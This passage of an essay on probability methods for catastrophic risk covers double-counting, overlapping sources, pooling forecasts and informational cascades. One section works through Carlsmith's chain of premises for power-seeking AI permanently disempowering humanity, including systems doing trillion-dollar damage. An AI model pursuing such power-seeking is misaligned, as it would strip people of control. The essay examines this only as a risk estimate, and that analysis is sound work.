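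Catastrophes supply very little new data, and holding back half of an 81-year record wastes information about the risk. When an analyst can list a model's possible settings and how plausible each was beforehand, she should use the whole record once, through the average. When she can't, she should give the model little or no credit for matching data that its builders had seen. The check by Barrett and colleagues is useful for catching a model that conflicts with history, but passing it is only weak evidence for a model, because 37 years without war had a 47% chance at a risk of 2% a year and a 72% chance at 0.9%. Barrett and colleagues note that many readers will find a limit of 8% too high to be a useful test.

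### Estimates built as a chain of steps

When an event has no precedent, people often estimate its probability by breaking it into steps and multiplying the probabilities of the steps. Carlsmith (2021) uses this method in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* to estimate the probability that AI systems permanently take power from humanity by 2070.

| Premise, given that all the earlier ones are true | Credence |
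|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how power works | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
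| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%, a figure Carlsmith later raised to above 10%.

In such a chain, one reason can affect several steps. Carlsmith expects regulation, liability and public backlash to make companies wary of deploying systems they don't trust, which lowers the third credence. He expects similar pressures to make them avoid trillion-dollar accidents, which lowers the fourth. Careless competitors raise both credences. Caution can be counted at both steps because it affects both, but it is a mistake to give it the same weight at the fourth step as at the third. The fourth step only arises in worlds where the third premise came true, and those tend to be less cautious.

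To illustrate the error with invented numbers, suppose the AI industry is equally likely to turn out careful or careless. In a careful industry, the third and fourth premises each have a 20% chance of being true, independently of each other. In a careless one, each has an 80% chance. Taken alone, each premise then has a probability of 50%, and multiplying gives 25%. But if the third premise is true, the probability that the industry is careless rises from 50% to 80%. The fourth premise then has a probability of 68%, and the correct product is 34%. The analyst who got 25% used a 50% chance of a careful industry for both premises, when it should have fallen to 20% for the fourth.

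An analyst can count fear twice in the same way. After correctly reaching 68%, she may remember how reckless the competitors are and raise the figure to 80%. But she had already counted that recklessness, which is why the figure was 68% and not 50%, so her new product of 40% is too high.

To prevent both mistakes, she should imagine at each step that the earlier premises have already come true, and ask what the world would then be like. If one factor matters at several steps, it is safer to calculate the whole chain separately for each case, as the example did for a careful and a careless industry, and then average the results. Beard and colleagues recommend Bayesian networks over fault trees for a similar reason. In a Bayesian network, the probability of each event depends explicitly on the events that influence it.

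The blogger titotal gives an example from politics in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. In 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages of the Republican nomination contest, and so a 2% chance of winning it. Trump won, which doesn't by itself refute a 2% forecast. But the forecast used the same 50% for every stage, even though a candidate who has survived four stages has shown strengths that should raise his chance of surviving the fifth.

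Carlsmith warns that people may fail to imagine properly what it would mean for the earlier premises to be true, and he says that his fourth credence went up "a lot" once he took the second and third as given. He also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again comes to about 5%. This agreement is only weak confirmation, because he deliberately kept his numbers consistent across the versions, and he doubts that the three-premise version removes much bias. Merging steps into a single broad premise can also hide several things that all have to happen.

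Carlsmith suggests adding a percentage point or two to his 5% estimate for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit his six premises, so an analyst who uses 6% or 7% as a prior would double-count those scenarios by adding them again. He also writes that he tried to allow for two general doubts, that such specific visions of the future are usually wrong and that his friends and colleagues are unusually worried about AI, so lowering the 5% for either reason would discount it twice.

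### Whether such priors have any basis

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to similar past events or a reliable theory, and that neither exists for extinction through AI. Both exist for asteroid impacts, since astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts using known physics. Without such a basis, they say, a probability is a guess, and the guesses differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction through AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the forecasters with strong track records put it very close to zero.

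Track records can't settle who is right either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who is perfect except that she never gives a probability below 1%. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that she was worse than a forecaster without this flaw. They also suspect that people's views on AI risk mostly reflect the priors they started with, because there is so little evidence that could change them. If they are right, keeping the evidence separate from the prior is harder than it sounds, because few people could say what went into their prior.

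Even the form of the question can shift a prior. In a survey reported by titotal, members of the public estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when they answered in percentages, and 1 in 15 million when they filled in "1 in X" after seeing examples of rare events such as death by lightning.

The objection is weaker for nuclear war. Laplace's rule gives 1.2% a year. Counting 1945 itself as a year with a nuclear war gives 2.4%, and another standard starting distribution, due to the statistician Harold Jeffreys, gives 0.6% for the 81 years without a nuclear war. All three choices are defensible, and their results differ by up to a factor of four. But these estimates cover any nuclear war, including one with a single explosion. In *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, a reply to Beard and colleagues, Baum (2020) stresses that the probability depends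 on how severe an event has to be to count. To estimate the risk of civilisation collapsing this way, the analyst also needs the probability that a nuclear war would cause collapse, which no historical record supplies.

Carlsmith calls his own probability estimates unstable and reports that his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% with his mood. He still defends giving numbers, because he thinks "significant risk" would communicate less and that precise guesses make it easier for people to see where they disagree. He adds that people's actions often amount to bets about the future whether or not they state a forecast. A government that ignores a risk, for example, is also acting on a view of how large it is. This is a good answer to anyone who hopes to do without a prior, but it doesn't show that 5% is better supported than 0.5%.

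Beard and colleagues accept much of the criticism. They found that all the AI estimates in their review relied at least partly on subjective opinion, and that researchers keep citing badly made estimates of various risks when better ones exist. But unlike the critics, they conclude that the prior is worth improving, because evidence about these risks is sparse and the prior therefore has an unusually large effect on the result. Baum thinks that better analyses will take large investments.

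Beard and colleagues describe one method that also limits the damage from a bad prior. The assessor states how far each piece of evidence should change a person's view, separately from that person's starting probability. Suppose an analyst's evidence on AI has a combined likelihood ratio of 4. A reader who started at 0.1% should move to 0.4%, one who started at 1% to 3.9%, and one who started at 10% to 31%. These readers can agree about the evidence despite their different priors, provided that none of them had already used it to reach their starting figure. If a decision would be the same at 0.4% and at 31%, the dispute over priors doesn't affect it. If the decision would differ, the analyst should show the decision-maker which starting figures would support each option.

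## Weighing sources that partly overlap

An analyst needs one combined likelihood ratio to tell people how much a body of evidence should change their estimates. When two items overlap, she has to work out the second item's ratio given the first. This ratio usually lies between 1, the value for an exact copy, and the ratio the second item would have on its own. It is often closer to 1 than people expect.

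### What a second report adds

To use invented numbers, suppose the analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain state has a secret biological weapons programme. An informant then reports that it does. Informants like him would report a programme 80% of the time if there were one and 20% if there weren't, so his report has a likelihood ratio of 4 and her credence rises to 31%. A second informant then says the same. Her credence should rise to 64% if he investigated for himself, but stay at 31% if he only repeated what the first informant told him.

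She may not know which he did. Let $c$ be the probability that he copied, and let $h$ and $f$ be the probabilities that an informant who investigated would report a programme if there is one and if there isn't. A copy always agrees with the original, so the ratio of the second report given the first is

$$\frac{c + (1-c)\,h}{c + (1-c)\,f}$$

With a 50% chance of copying, the ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. Her credence should rise to 40%, well short of the midpoint between 31% and 64%, because agreement is itself a sign of copying. If there is no programme, an independent informant would contradict the first one 80% of the time, so five out of six agreeing reports would be copies. Even a 10% chance of copying lowers the ratio from 4 to 2.9.

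Some evidence falls outside these limits. Shiller and colleagues mention theories of consciousness on which certain features matter only in combination, for example because two of them are jointly necessary. Under such a theory, the second feature is stronger evidence once the first has been found than it would be alone. The ratio can also drop below 1. If the second informant uses the same odd phrases as the first, the analyst may suspect that somebody coached them both, which could make a programme seem less likely than it did after one report.

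### Dividing out what two people share

Often two people have each turned their evidence into odds already, and the analyst wants to combine the results. Multiplying the two sets of odds counts everything they have in common twice, so she has to divide by it once. If they started from the same prior,

$$\text{combined odds} = \frac{\text{first person's odds} \times \text{second person's odds}}{\text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio of the shared evidence}}$$

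In the coin example from Pruss, the observers' odds of 27:1 and 1:9 for a heads bias multiply to 3:1. The prior odds were even, so they drop out. The four tails that both observers saw have a likelihood ratio of 1/81, and dividing 3 by 1/81 gives the correct odds of 243:1. Multiplying the observers' odds understated the support for a heads bias because it counted the shared tails twice. Had the observers shared two heads and no tails, the correct odds would have been 1:3. The correct odds could therefore be anything from 1:3 to 243:1, depending on which tosses both observers saw.

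When combining two estimates that share a prior, it is easy to forget to divide by the prior odds, and with rare events the mistake is large. Suppose two analysts both start from a 2% chance of nuclear war. Each finds separate evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4, so each arrives at 7.5%, or odds of 4:49. Multiplying these odds gives 0.7%, less than either started with, because the product includes the low prior twice. Dividing by the prior odds of 1:49 gives 16:49, or about 25%.

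A simpler remedy for overlap is to add up everyone's log-odds and multiply the total by a fixed weight. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), which matches rules for combining probabilities to the situations they suit, finds that this can correct exactly for plain repetition. For example, if two people start from even odds and have identical evidence, a weight of one half is right. For more general kinds of sharing, someone has to know which evidence they share. In Pruss's example, the weight would have to be 5, since 3 to the fifth power is 243, and someone who had only the two sets of odds would have no reason to choose it.

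### How many independent sources a group is worth

When many sources overlap in roughly the same way, a formula can replace the item-by-item calculation. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied sources that each estimate the same quantity with some error. If the errors of any two sources have a correlation of $r$, then $k$ sources are worth

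$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

independent ones. The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging $k$ independent estimates divides the variance of a single estimate by $k$. If the errors are correlated, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of $1 + (k-1)r$, because the shared part of the error doesn't cancel.

With a correlation of $r = 0.5$, two sources are worth 1.33 independent ones, three are worth 1.5 and ten are worth 1.8. The total never exceeds 2, because the formula approaches $1/r$ as the number of sources $k$ grows. At a correlation of 0.1, the limit is 10. Clemen and Winkler call such upper limits "remarkably low".

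Suppose the analyst has ten reports that favour war, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If the reports were independent, they would multiply the odds by 58 and raise a credence of 2% to 54%. If they overlap enough to be worth only 1.8 independent reports, they multiply the odds by 1.5 to the power of 1.8, or about 2.1, and raise the credence to 4%.

The formula assumes normally distributed errors, equally precise sources, and the same known correlation between every pair. Clemen and Winkler concentrated on the normal case because it is tractable and should often be a reasonable approximation. It suits ten forecasts of a doubling time better than a mix of memos, rumours and test results.

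The correlation in the formula is between the sources' errors, which can be correlated even if no source copied another. *Fusing Data with Correlations* (Pochampally, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2014) compares five programs that extract facts from Barack Obama's Wikipedia page. Two of them reported that he died in 1982, because both misread a sentence about his father. Three programs with similar extraction rules agreed on five facts, of which three (60%) were true, no better than the 57% to 67% those programs achieved individually. Two programs that read different parts of the page agreed on only two facts, but both were true. This example is far too small to prove anything, but it illustrates why the analyst should ask how sources work as well as whom they quote.

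Artificial agents make it easy to add reports without adding evidence. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) simulates reports that all come from one source, and finds that counting reports instead of sources can make probabilities badly miscalibrated. Because this dependence is built into the simulation, the result doesn't establish how strongly real agents' errors are correlated.

The analyst still has to estimate $r$. *Bayesian combination of correlated subjective probability estimates* (Trick, Jäkel and Rothkopf, 2026) takes an earlier model of how each forecaster's estimates are distributed when a claim is true and when it is false, and drops its assumption that forecasters are independent. Learning those distributions requires many questions with known answers, which catastrophes don't provide. An analyst could measure the correlation on short-term questions instead, but forecasters who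 make separate mistakes about next month's elections may well rely on the same theory about the end of the century.

Alternatively, she can judge the correlation herself. *Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) found that people who stated a correlation directly gave less variable answers than people whose correlations the experimenters derived from other kinds of questions. Training and familiarity with the variables helped somewhat, and averaging the results of several methods could also help.

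Since any such judgement is rough, she should calculate the result for several values of $r$. *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* shows how to do this for researchers who count the observations that support a theory. The researcher states how strongly pairs of observations are correlated, then replaces the distribution for independent observations with the beta-binomial, a standard distribution for clustered data. Under this method, the researcher reports the result of this exact calculation, which rescaling the number of observations only approximates.

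It can be reasonable not to model the overlap at all. Shiller and colleagues assumed conditional independence for their 206 indicators partly because relations among correlated indicators are much harder to specify, and because the extra parameters would make it easier to fit the model to noise. Their choice is understandable, since 206 indicators form more than 21,000 pairs. An analyst with ten items has only 45 pairs and can ignore most of them.

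### Pooling evidence instead of probabilities

Babic, Gaba and colleagues (2025), in *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians*, argue that groups should combine their members' evidence before calculating a probability, which they call the evidence-first method. Robert Clemen proposed a similar approach in 1987 in *Combining Overlapping Information*.

In their main example, two members of a hiring committee estimate the chance that a developer's next television show will succeed. Ahmed knows eight of the developer's shows, six of which succeeded. Beatrice also knows eight, two of which succeeded. Both start by assuming that every success rate is equally likely, which has the same effect as having already seen one success and one failure. Ahmed therefore estimates 7/10 and Beatrice 3/10.

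Averaging gives 50%. But when they compare lists, they find two failures that appear on both. Together they know eight successes and six failures. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure gives 9/16, or 56%. They add the imaginary shows only once, for the same reason that the prior odds appear only once in the formula for combining odds. If they added them once per person, two people who knew of no shows would become more confident just by combining their lists.

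The method also tracks how much evidence lies behind the probability, which Babic and colleagues call its resilience. If the committee then watches three more of her shows and all of them fail, its estimate drops from 56% to 47%. With twice as much evidence behind the original 56%, it would drop only to 51%. A committee that had recorded only the 56% wouldn't know how much to lower its estimate. Similarly, an analyst who had recorded only a pooled estimate of nuclear risk wouldn't know how much to change it after one more near miss.

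To use the method, people must be able to show each other their evidence, recognise which parts are the same, and agree on what they would have believed without any evidence. Two people and two possible outcomes require six counts, and the number grows quickly as more people join. Babic and colleagues think these conditions are easier to meet than they look. That is plausible for a committee whose members can talk, but less so for published forecasts whose writers have forgotten much of what they read.

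A further limitation, which matters more for catastrophes, is that they present the method for estimating a proportion from similar cases, such as shows or coin tosses. If two people have each seen 1,000 separate cases and both estimate a rate of 10%, their pooled estimate should still be about 10%. A rival rule, which multiplies their odds, would give about 1%. But for a claim that is either true or false, such as whether a state has a secret weapons programme, independent evidence does multiply. Two people who both say 10% may together have reason to say 1% or 40%, depending on the probability they started with. The analyst therefore has to know whether a 10% estimate is a proportion of cases or the probability that a single claim is true. For true-or-false claims, she can still pool the evidence first by merging the two evidence records, deleting duplicates and giving each remaining entry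 a likelihood ratio that takes account of the entries above it.

### When nobody knows the overlap

If the evidence behind two estimates is lost or secret, the method of Babic and colleagues still limits what the pooled estimate can be. Take two analysts who have each reviewed 50 missile alarms and found one that nearly led to a launch, so that both put the rate at 2%. (The numbers are again invented.) If both found the same dangerous alarm but reviewed different harmless ones, they have seen one dangerous alarm in 99, a rate of 1%. If they reviewed the same 49 harmless alarms but found different dangerous ones, they have seen two in 51, or 3.9%. In general, two estimates $p_1$ and $p_2$ based on equal amounts of evidence, with $p_1$ no larger than $p_2$, can combine to anything in the range

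$$\frac{p_2}{2 - p_1} < p^* < \frac{p_1 + p_2}{1 + p_2}$$

Babic and colleagues point out that this range is narrowest when the estimates are close to 0 or 1. That is true in percentage points, but for small risks the range is wider relative to the estimates. Two estimates of 50% allow anything from 33% to 67%, a factor of two, while two estimates of 2% allow a factor of nearly four. The factor matters more to anyone who sets a budget in proportion to the risk.

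Averaging gives 2% in the alarm example, which is inside the range, but there is no particular reason to think it is right. For proportions, averaging is correct when the two people have equal amounts of evidence and share almost none of it. If one has more evidence, her estimate should get proportionally more weight. Averaging is also correct when one estimate is an exact copy of the other, since the average equals both. It is wrong when successes and failures overlap unequally, as they did for the hiring committee. Another problem, for true-or-false claims, is that the average always stays within the range of the individual estimates, however much independent evidence points the same way.

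Engineers face the same problem when they combine readings from several sensors whose errors may be related in unknown ways. In 1997, Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann introduced a method for this called covariance intersection. If the estimates were independent, one would add their precisions, where precision is 1 divided by the variance. Covariance intersection instead takes a weighted average of the precisions, so two equally precise estimates of a quantity count as no more precise than one. Shao and colleagues describe the method as giving up information to protect against repeated evidence.

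An analyst can do something similar with likelihood ratios by taking their geometric mean instead of their product. Two reports that each have a ratio of 4 then have a combined ratio of 4, which raises her estimate from 2% to 7.5%. If the reports were really independent, she should have raised it to 25%. Engineers call their method conservative because it avoids overstating precision, but an analyst who underweights a warning will underestimate the danger.

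### When to make a pooled forecast more extreme

People who combine forecasts sometimes push the average further from 50%, which they call extremising. Babic and colleagues explain when this makes sense. Suppose a company's heads of marketing, finance and operations each see a 97% chance that it will break even next year. Each knows a different part of the business, so their evidence is probably mostly separate. Averaging their forecasts loses information, and the group should be more confident than any one of them.

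How much more confident they should be together depends on where they started. Suppose their evidence is independent. If all three began at even odds, each has evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 32, and together they should be 99.997% confident. But if they all began at 95% because most companies like theirs break even, each has evidence with a ratio of only 1.7, and together they should be 98.9% confident.

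Babic and colleagues derive the size of the push for two people who estimate a proportion, have equal amounts of separate evidence and share a prior centred on one half. If the prior is worth $d$ imaginary successes and $d$ imaginary failures, and $n$ is the number of cases behind each person's estimate, including the imaginary ones, their average $\bar p$ should become

$$p^* = \bar p + \left(\bar p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\frac{d}{n-d}$$

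Pushing the average away from one half corrects for double-counting. Both estimates contain the same prior, which pulled each of them towards one half, and the formula removes one of the two pulls. If the prior is centred elsewhere, the formula pushes the average away from that point instead.

For rare catastrophes, the usual advice to extremise forecasts by pushing them away from 50% can move them in the wrong direction. Two analysts who started at 2% and each reached 7.5% on separate evidence should raise their estimates to 25% when they combine that evidence, but the usual rule would lower them. Extremising is also unjustified when forecasters have read the same reports, because their average already fully reflects the shared evidence and pushing it further would count that evidence again. Someone who wants to extremise forecasts about AI or nuclear war therefore needs to know the forecasters'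 common starting point and have some reason to think that different evidence moved each of them away from it.

### Counting each source once

Because overlap is hard to measure, one simple rule is to keep only one report from each source. *LEAP* (2026) describes a forecasting system that does this. A language model rates each item of evidence separately and labels it with its source, and the system then keeps one item per label. The system can also have the model rate the same item several times. The level of agreement among those ratings can reduce the item's weight or leave it unchanged, but never increase it, so repeated ratings don't count as extra evidence.

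Shao and colleagues measured the loss from using such a rule. In their simulated worlds, two sources each form a view on a yes-or-no question and issue three reports, each of which may garble that view. Every report is correct 65% of the time, but errors can come from the source's view or from the report. At a dependence of 0, the source is always right and each report garbles its view 35% of the time, so all errors are independent. At 0.3, the source is right 75% of the time and each report garbles its view 20% of the time. At 0.6, the figures are 69% and 10%. At 1, the source is right 65% of the time and its reports are exact copies.

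A further report adds less when more of the error comes from the source. One report has a likelihood ratio of 0.65/0.35, or 1.86. The table gives the ratios for a second and third report that agree with the first, and the resulting credence for someone who started at 50%.

| Dependence | Second report, given the first | Third report, given both | Independent reports the three are worth | Credence |
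|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.86 | 1.86 | 3.0 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.39 | 1.12 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.16 | 1.02 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 65% |

The formula from Clemen and Winkler gives 1.88 and 1.36 for the two middle rows. Both values are slightly too high because the formula assumes estimates with normal errors, while these reports are yes-or-no answers.

Shao and colleagues then compared simple rules with the exact answer across all combinations of reports from the two sources. The next table gives each rule's typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) in percentage points.

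| Rule | Dependence 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count every report in full | 0 | 10 | 14 | 17 |
| Keep each source's earliest report | 21 | 15 | 11 | 0 |
| Count the majority view of each source as one report | 14 | 7 | 3 | 0 |

Keeping only the earliest report does badly partly because that report sometimes disagrees with the source's other reports. When a source's reports split two to one, together they should count as exactly one report for the majority view, at every level of dependence below 1. Someone who wants to count each source once should therefore look at all its reports and take the majority view. At the two middle levels of dependence, this majority rule was the best of the three, and it needs no estimate of the correlation.

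The same team tested whether language models benefit from an instruction to use only each source's earliest report. Four commercial models answered 2,976 of these problems with and without this instruction. The prompts stated how reliable the reports were and how strongly they depended on each other, which was enough information to calculate the exact answer.

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost perfect without the instruction. When given it, they followed it every time, which made their answers worse whenever the reports weren't exact copies. With independent reports, their typical error rose from almost zero to 21 percentage points.

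Claude Haiku 5.5 gave agreeing reports too much weight, counting three exact copies as nearly three separate reports. The instruction reduced the model's typical error from 18 points to 3 when the reports were copies, but raised it from 12 points to 21 when they were independent.

GPT-6 Luna instead tended to stay near the prior and made too little use of the reports. The instruction slightly reduced its error with independent reports, from 28 points to 25, even though Luna almost never gave the rule's answer when that answer differed from the prior. The instruction had no clear effect at the other levels of dependence.

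The instruction thus helped a model that overcounted but harmed models that already weighed the evidence correctly. A gentler note warning against both overcounting and undercounting did almost no harm to any of the four models, but it also helped very little. In a smaller follow-up, Shao and colleagues described the dependence in words and withheld the exact figures. Opus and Sol then matched the exact answer in fewer than half of the problems, so their near-perfect scores had depended on figures that readers of real reports never have.

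Different human readers probably need different advice too. Most participants in Enke and Zimmermann's experiment either corrected almost fully for an overlap or ignored it. Telling all of them to count each source once would help those who ignored the overlap, but could lead the others to discard evidence they had been weighing correctly.

### The doubling times as odds

The four statements that AI task lengths double every 3 to 4.5 months all go back to METR's tests. Suppose the analyst wants to know whether task lengths will keep doubling at least that fast until the end of 2027. She starts at 20%, or odds of 1:4, and judges that any one of the statements would have a ratio of 3 if it were the only one she had seen. To connect this with catastrophe, suppose she also puts the probability of losing control over AI within ten years at 10% if the fast trend continues and 2% if it doesn't.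 (These numbers, like the ratios that follow, are invented.)

If she treats the statements as four independent findings, she multiplies the odds by 81. If she counts only METR's, she multiplies them by 3. She can instead count METR's statement in full and give each of the others a ratio for what it adds. AISI's calculation shows that growth is also fast at 80% reliability, which METR's 50% figure did not show, so she gives it 1.2. The two forecasters at the AI Futures Project add their judgement of the current pace, which she gives 1.1. Anthropic sees its own models at work and might have noticed if the trend were badly wrong, but its calculation is unknown, so she gives it 1.05.

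| How she counts the four statements | Combined ratio | Credence in continued fast doubling | Credence in loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| As four independent findings | 81 | 95% | 9.6% |
| As one finding | 3 | 43% | 5.4% |
| As one finding plus increments | 4.2 | 51% | 6.1% |

Double-counting the statements makes her estimate for loss of control nearly twice as high as counting them once. The error is limited because the evidence affects that estimate only through the question about the trend. Even if she counted a hundred more articles repeating METR's figure, the estimate couldn't rise above 10%.

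She can check her increments against the formula from Clemen and Winkler. Her combined ratio of 4.2 is what 1.3 independent statements would give, and four statements count as 1.3 independent ones if their errors have a correlation of about 0.7. That correlation may be too low for statements that rest on the same measurements. At a correlation of 0.9, the four would count as 1.08 independent statements, the combined ratio would be 3.3, and her credence in continued fast doubling would be 45% instead of 51%.

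AISI's cybersecurity result comes from separate tests, so she adds it as another entry. On its own it might also have a likelihood ratio of 3, but she lowers this to 2 because AISI's tests and METR's could be wrong in some of the same ways. Her credence in continued fast doubling then rises from 51% to 68%, and her credence in loss of control from 6.1% to 7.4%. This result moves her further than the three statements that reuse METR's data, which together multiply the odds by only 1.4.

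## Adding other people's probabilities to your own

The analyst could weigh METR's results against AISI's because both organisations explain how they got them. She can do much less with an expert's estimate that the chance of nuclear war in the next ten years is 10% if he doesn't explain it. His estimate may reflect evidence she lacks, or it may rest entirely on a book she has already taken into account. It may also be a sign that she has misjudged evidence they share.

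She can often find out which case applies by asking for his reasons. She then has both his reasons and the opinion he based on them.

### When reasons replace an opinion

Yudkowsky's essay *Argument Screens Off Authority* explains this kind of overlap with a lawn sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night. While it runs, the pavement is slippery 90% of the time. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%, and someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should put it at 90%. In the language of probability theory, the sprinkler "screens off" the night, because in this example night makes the pavement slippery only through the sprinkler. The second person should therefore stay at 90% after learning that it is also night.

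Yudkowsky thinks arguments and experts are related in the same way. True claims tend to have good arguments in their favour, and experts hear those arguments and come to believe the claims. Someone who knows the argument fully therefore has little left to learn from the expert's belief:

$$P(\text{claim} \mid \text{argument, expert's belief}) = P(\text{claim} \mid \text{argument})$$

If the expert explains that he based his 10% estimate on the leaked memo and an old crisis the analyst had overlooked, she should add the crisis to her evidence record and leave out his estimate.

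The equation holds only if she has heard the whole argument and can judge it. Yudkowsky accepts that this never quite happens. A real authority is more likely to know of any counterevidence, and some steps in an argument depend on intuitions that take decades to acquire. One commenter on the essay wrote that the arguments people present are often a small fraction of what convinced them. Another pointed out that an expert and an amateur who know all the same facts about a murder will still not judge them equally well.

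An expert's opinion can be useful even to someone who has heard all his reasons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst would put the chance of war at 10% if the expert's argument is sound and at 2% if it is flawed, and at first thinks the two are equally likely. She then reads the argument and thinks she has found a flaw. She detects flaws in 80% of flawed arguments and mistakenly sees them in 20% of sound ones, so she should be 80% sure that this argument is flawed. That puts her estimate of war at 3.6%. The expert has checked the same argument and calls it sound, as he does with 90% of sound arguments and 30% of flawed ones. If the two of them make mistakes independently, the chance of a flaw drops to 57% and her estimate of war rises to 5.4%.

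Suppose a forecaster hears a colleague's estimate of the probability of war, and it differs from hers even though both have read the same argument. She learns nothing new about war, but she does learn that she may have misread the argument. She learns less if they trained under the same teacher and share the same blind spots.

### Whether this counts the reasons twice

Philosophers discuss a harder case, in which two equally capable people study the same evidence and disagree. Suppose one estimates 2% and the other 10%. On one view, they should give both estimates equal weight and settle somewhere in between, whatever the evidence supports. On the opposite view, only the evidence matters, and whoever read it correctly should keep their estimate. Thomas Kelly's total evidence view, from his 2010 paper *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence*, holds that what a person should believe depends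 on both what the evidence supports and what capable people concluded from it. If the evidence supports 2%, the person who said 2% should move less than the person who said 10%.

Using both other people's opinions and the evidence behind them looks like double-counting, because the opinions come from that evidence. One way to avoid this is to say that a judgement screens off the evidence behind it, so that someone who knows what a competent person concluded can ignore the evidence itself. In *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, Brian Weatherson rejects this view because it leads to a regress. If a person's first judgement replaces the evidence, then the judgement she makes after reflecting on the first should replace that one, and so on without end. Yudkowsky also avoids double-counting, but by letting the evidence screen off the judgement.

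Bayes' rule lets a person count the evidence in full and then count someone else's opinion only for what it adds given that evidence. The opinion can add something for anyone except a reader who never makes mistakes. In the example of the disputed argument, the expert was three times as likely to endorse a sound argument as a flawed one, and the analyst applied that ratio to the question of whether the argument was sound. Applying it to the odds of war would have double-counted the evidence and raised her probability from 3.6% to 10.1%, which is more than the argument supports even if it is certainly sound.

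So the charge doesn't refute Kelly's view, but the view is hard to apply. The analyst has to estimate how often she and the expert misjudge arguments of this kind, and neither of them has a track record with arguments about catastrophe.

### How a hundred people can carry the evidence of two

When people state their opinions one after another, evidence can be lost even if everyone reasons well. The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described this process in a 1992 paper and called it an informational cascade.

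Suppose a hundred experts say in turn whether a certain state has a secret weapons programme. At the start, the chances are even. Each expert has one private clue, which is right two times in three, and the clues are conditionally independent. Everyone hears the earlier verdicts but not the clues behind them. An expert who finds the evidence evenly balanced goes with his own clue. (In the original model he tosses a coin, which complicates the sums without changing the lesson.)

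The first expert's clue points to a programme, so he says yes, and the odds are now 2:1. If the second expert's clue pointed the other way, the two clues would cancel, and he would go with his own and say no. He says yes, so everyone can tell that his clue also points to a programme, and the odds rise to 4:1. A contrary clue would lower the third expert's odds only to 2:1, so he says yes whatever his clue is. The others therefore learn nothing from his answer, and the fourth expert and everyone after him are in the same position.

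The hundred verdicts reflect only two clues, so the correct credence is 80%. Someone who treated them as a hundred independent opinions would be almost certain. Groups like this one settle on the wrong answer one time in five, whereas a majority of a hundred independent clues would be wrong less than one time in a thousand.

The third expert was right to trust two clues over one, but everyone after him was worse off because they never heard about his clue. Because a cascade rests on so little evidence, it is also easy to break. If somebody publishes one contrary clue of the same quality, the odds drop to 2:1, and the next expert whose own clue is also contrary will say no.

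Experts who give probabilities instead of verdicts reveal more of their evidence. If the first three clues all point to a programme, the three experts will say 67%, 80% and 89%, and a listener who knows the order can work out each clue from the change. But the third figure already includes the evidence behind the first two. Multiplying all three sets of odds, 2:1, 4:1 and 8:1, gives 64:1, or 98%, when the right answer is the last expert's 89%. Published estimates of catastrophe rarely come with a clear order and a shared starting point, so readers usually can't work out what evidence each one adds.

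### Opinions that come back

In a cascade each person speaks once, but colleagues talk for years, and somebody else may later repeat what one of them said. Peter DeMarzo, Dimitri Vayanos and Jeffrey Zwiebel (2003) used the term "persuasion bias" for the failure to allow for this repetition. In their model, people treat whatever they hear in each conversation as new information. A person's influence then depends on who listens to him as well as on how much he knows.

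Suppose eleven researchers each have an equally good, independent estimate of some risk. The best combined estimate is a plain average, which gives each estimate 9% of the weight. One researcher talks to all the others, who talk only to him, and in every round each person averages his current figure with the figures he hears. After one round the well-connected researcher has the best combined estimate, and the others would have it too if they copied his figure and stopped there.

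Instead they carry on. He hears his own first estimate back from ten people, mixed with theirs, and averages it in again. The group eventually agrees on a figure in which his original estimate has 35% of the weight and each of the others has about 6%. From outside, this looks like eleven researchers who discussed the matter thoroughly and reached a consensus. (Repetition also makes a claim feel familiar, which is a separate problem.)

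### Stating two numbers

One way to avoid double-counting is for people to report two credences. A person's independent impression is the credence she would hold based on the evidence and arguments, without deferring to what others believe. Her all-things-considered credence also takes other people's opinions into account. For example, an analyst might report 7.5% based on her own evidence and 9% after hearing from an expert.

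Anyone combining people's probabilities needs to know whether they were formed before or after those people compared notes. The two analysts described earlier each went from 2% to 7.5% on separate evidence. Those were their independent impressions, and after comparing notes both correctly moved to 25%. A colleague who receives the two 7.5% figures can multiply their odds, divide by the odds of the shared 2% prior, and also get 25%. If he does the same with the two 25% figures, he counts the evidence twice and gets 84%. Averaging would give the right answer for the 25% figures, but would leave him at 7.5% if he had the independent impressions.

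It is therefore better to pool impressions and to act on all-things-considered credences. An analyst who sets a budget using only her own impression ignores what other people know, but if she reports only her all-things-considered credence, it is harder for others to tell what she contributed.

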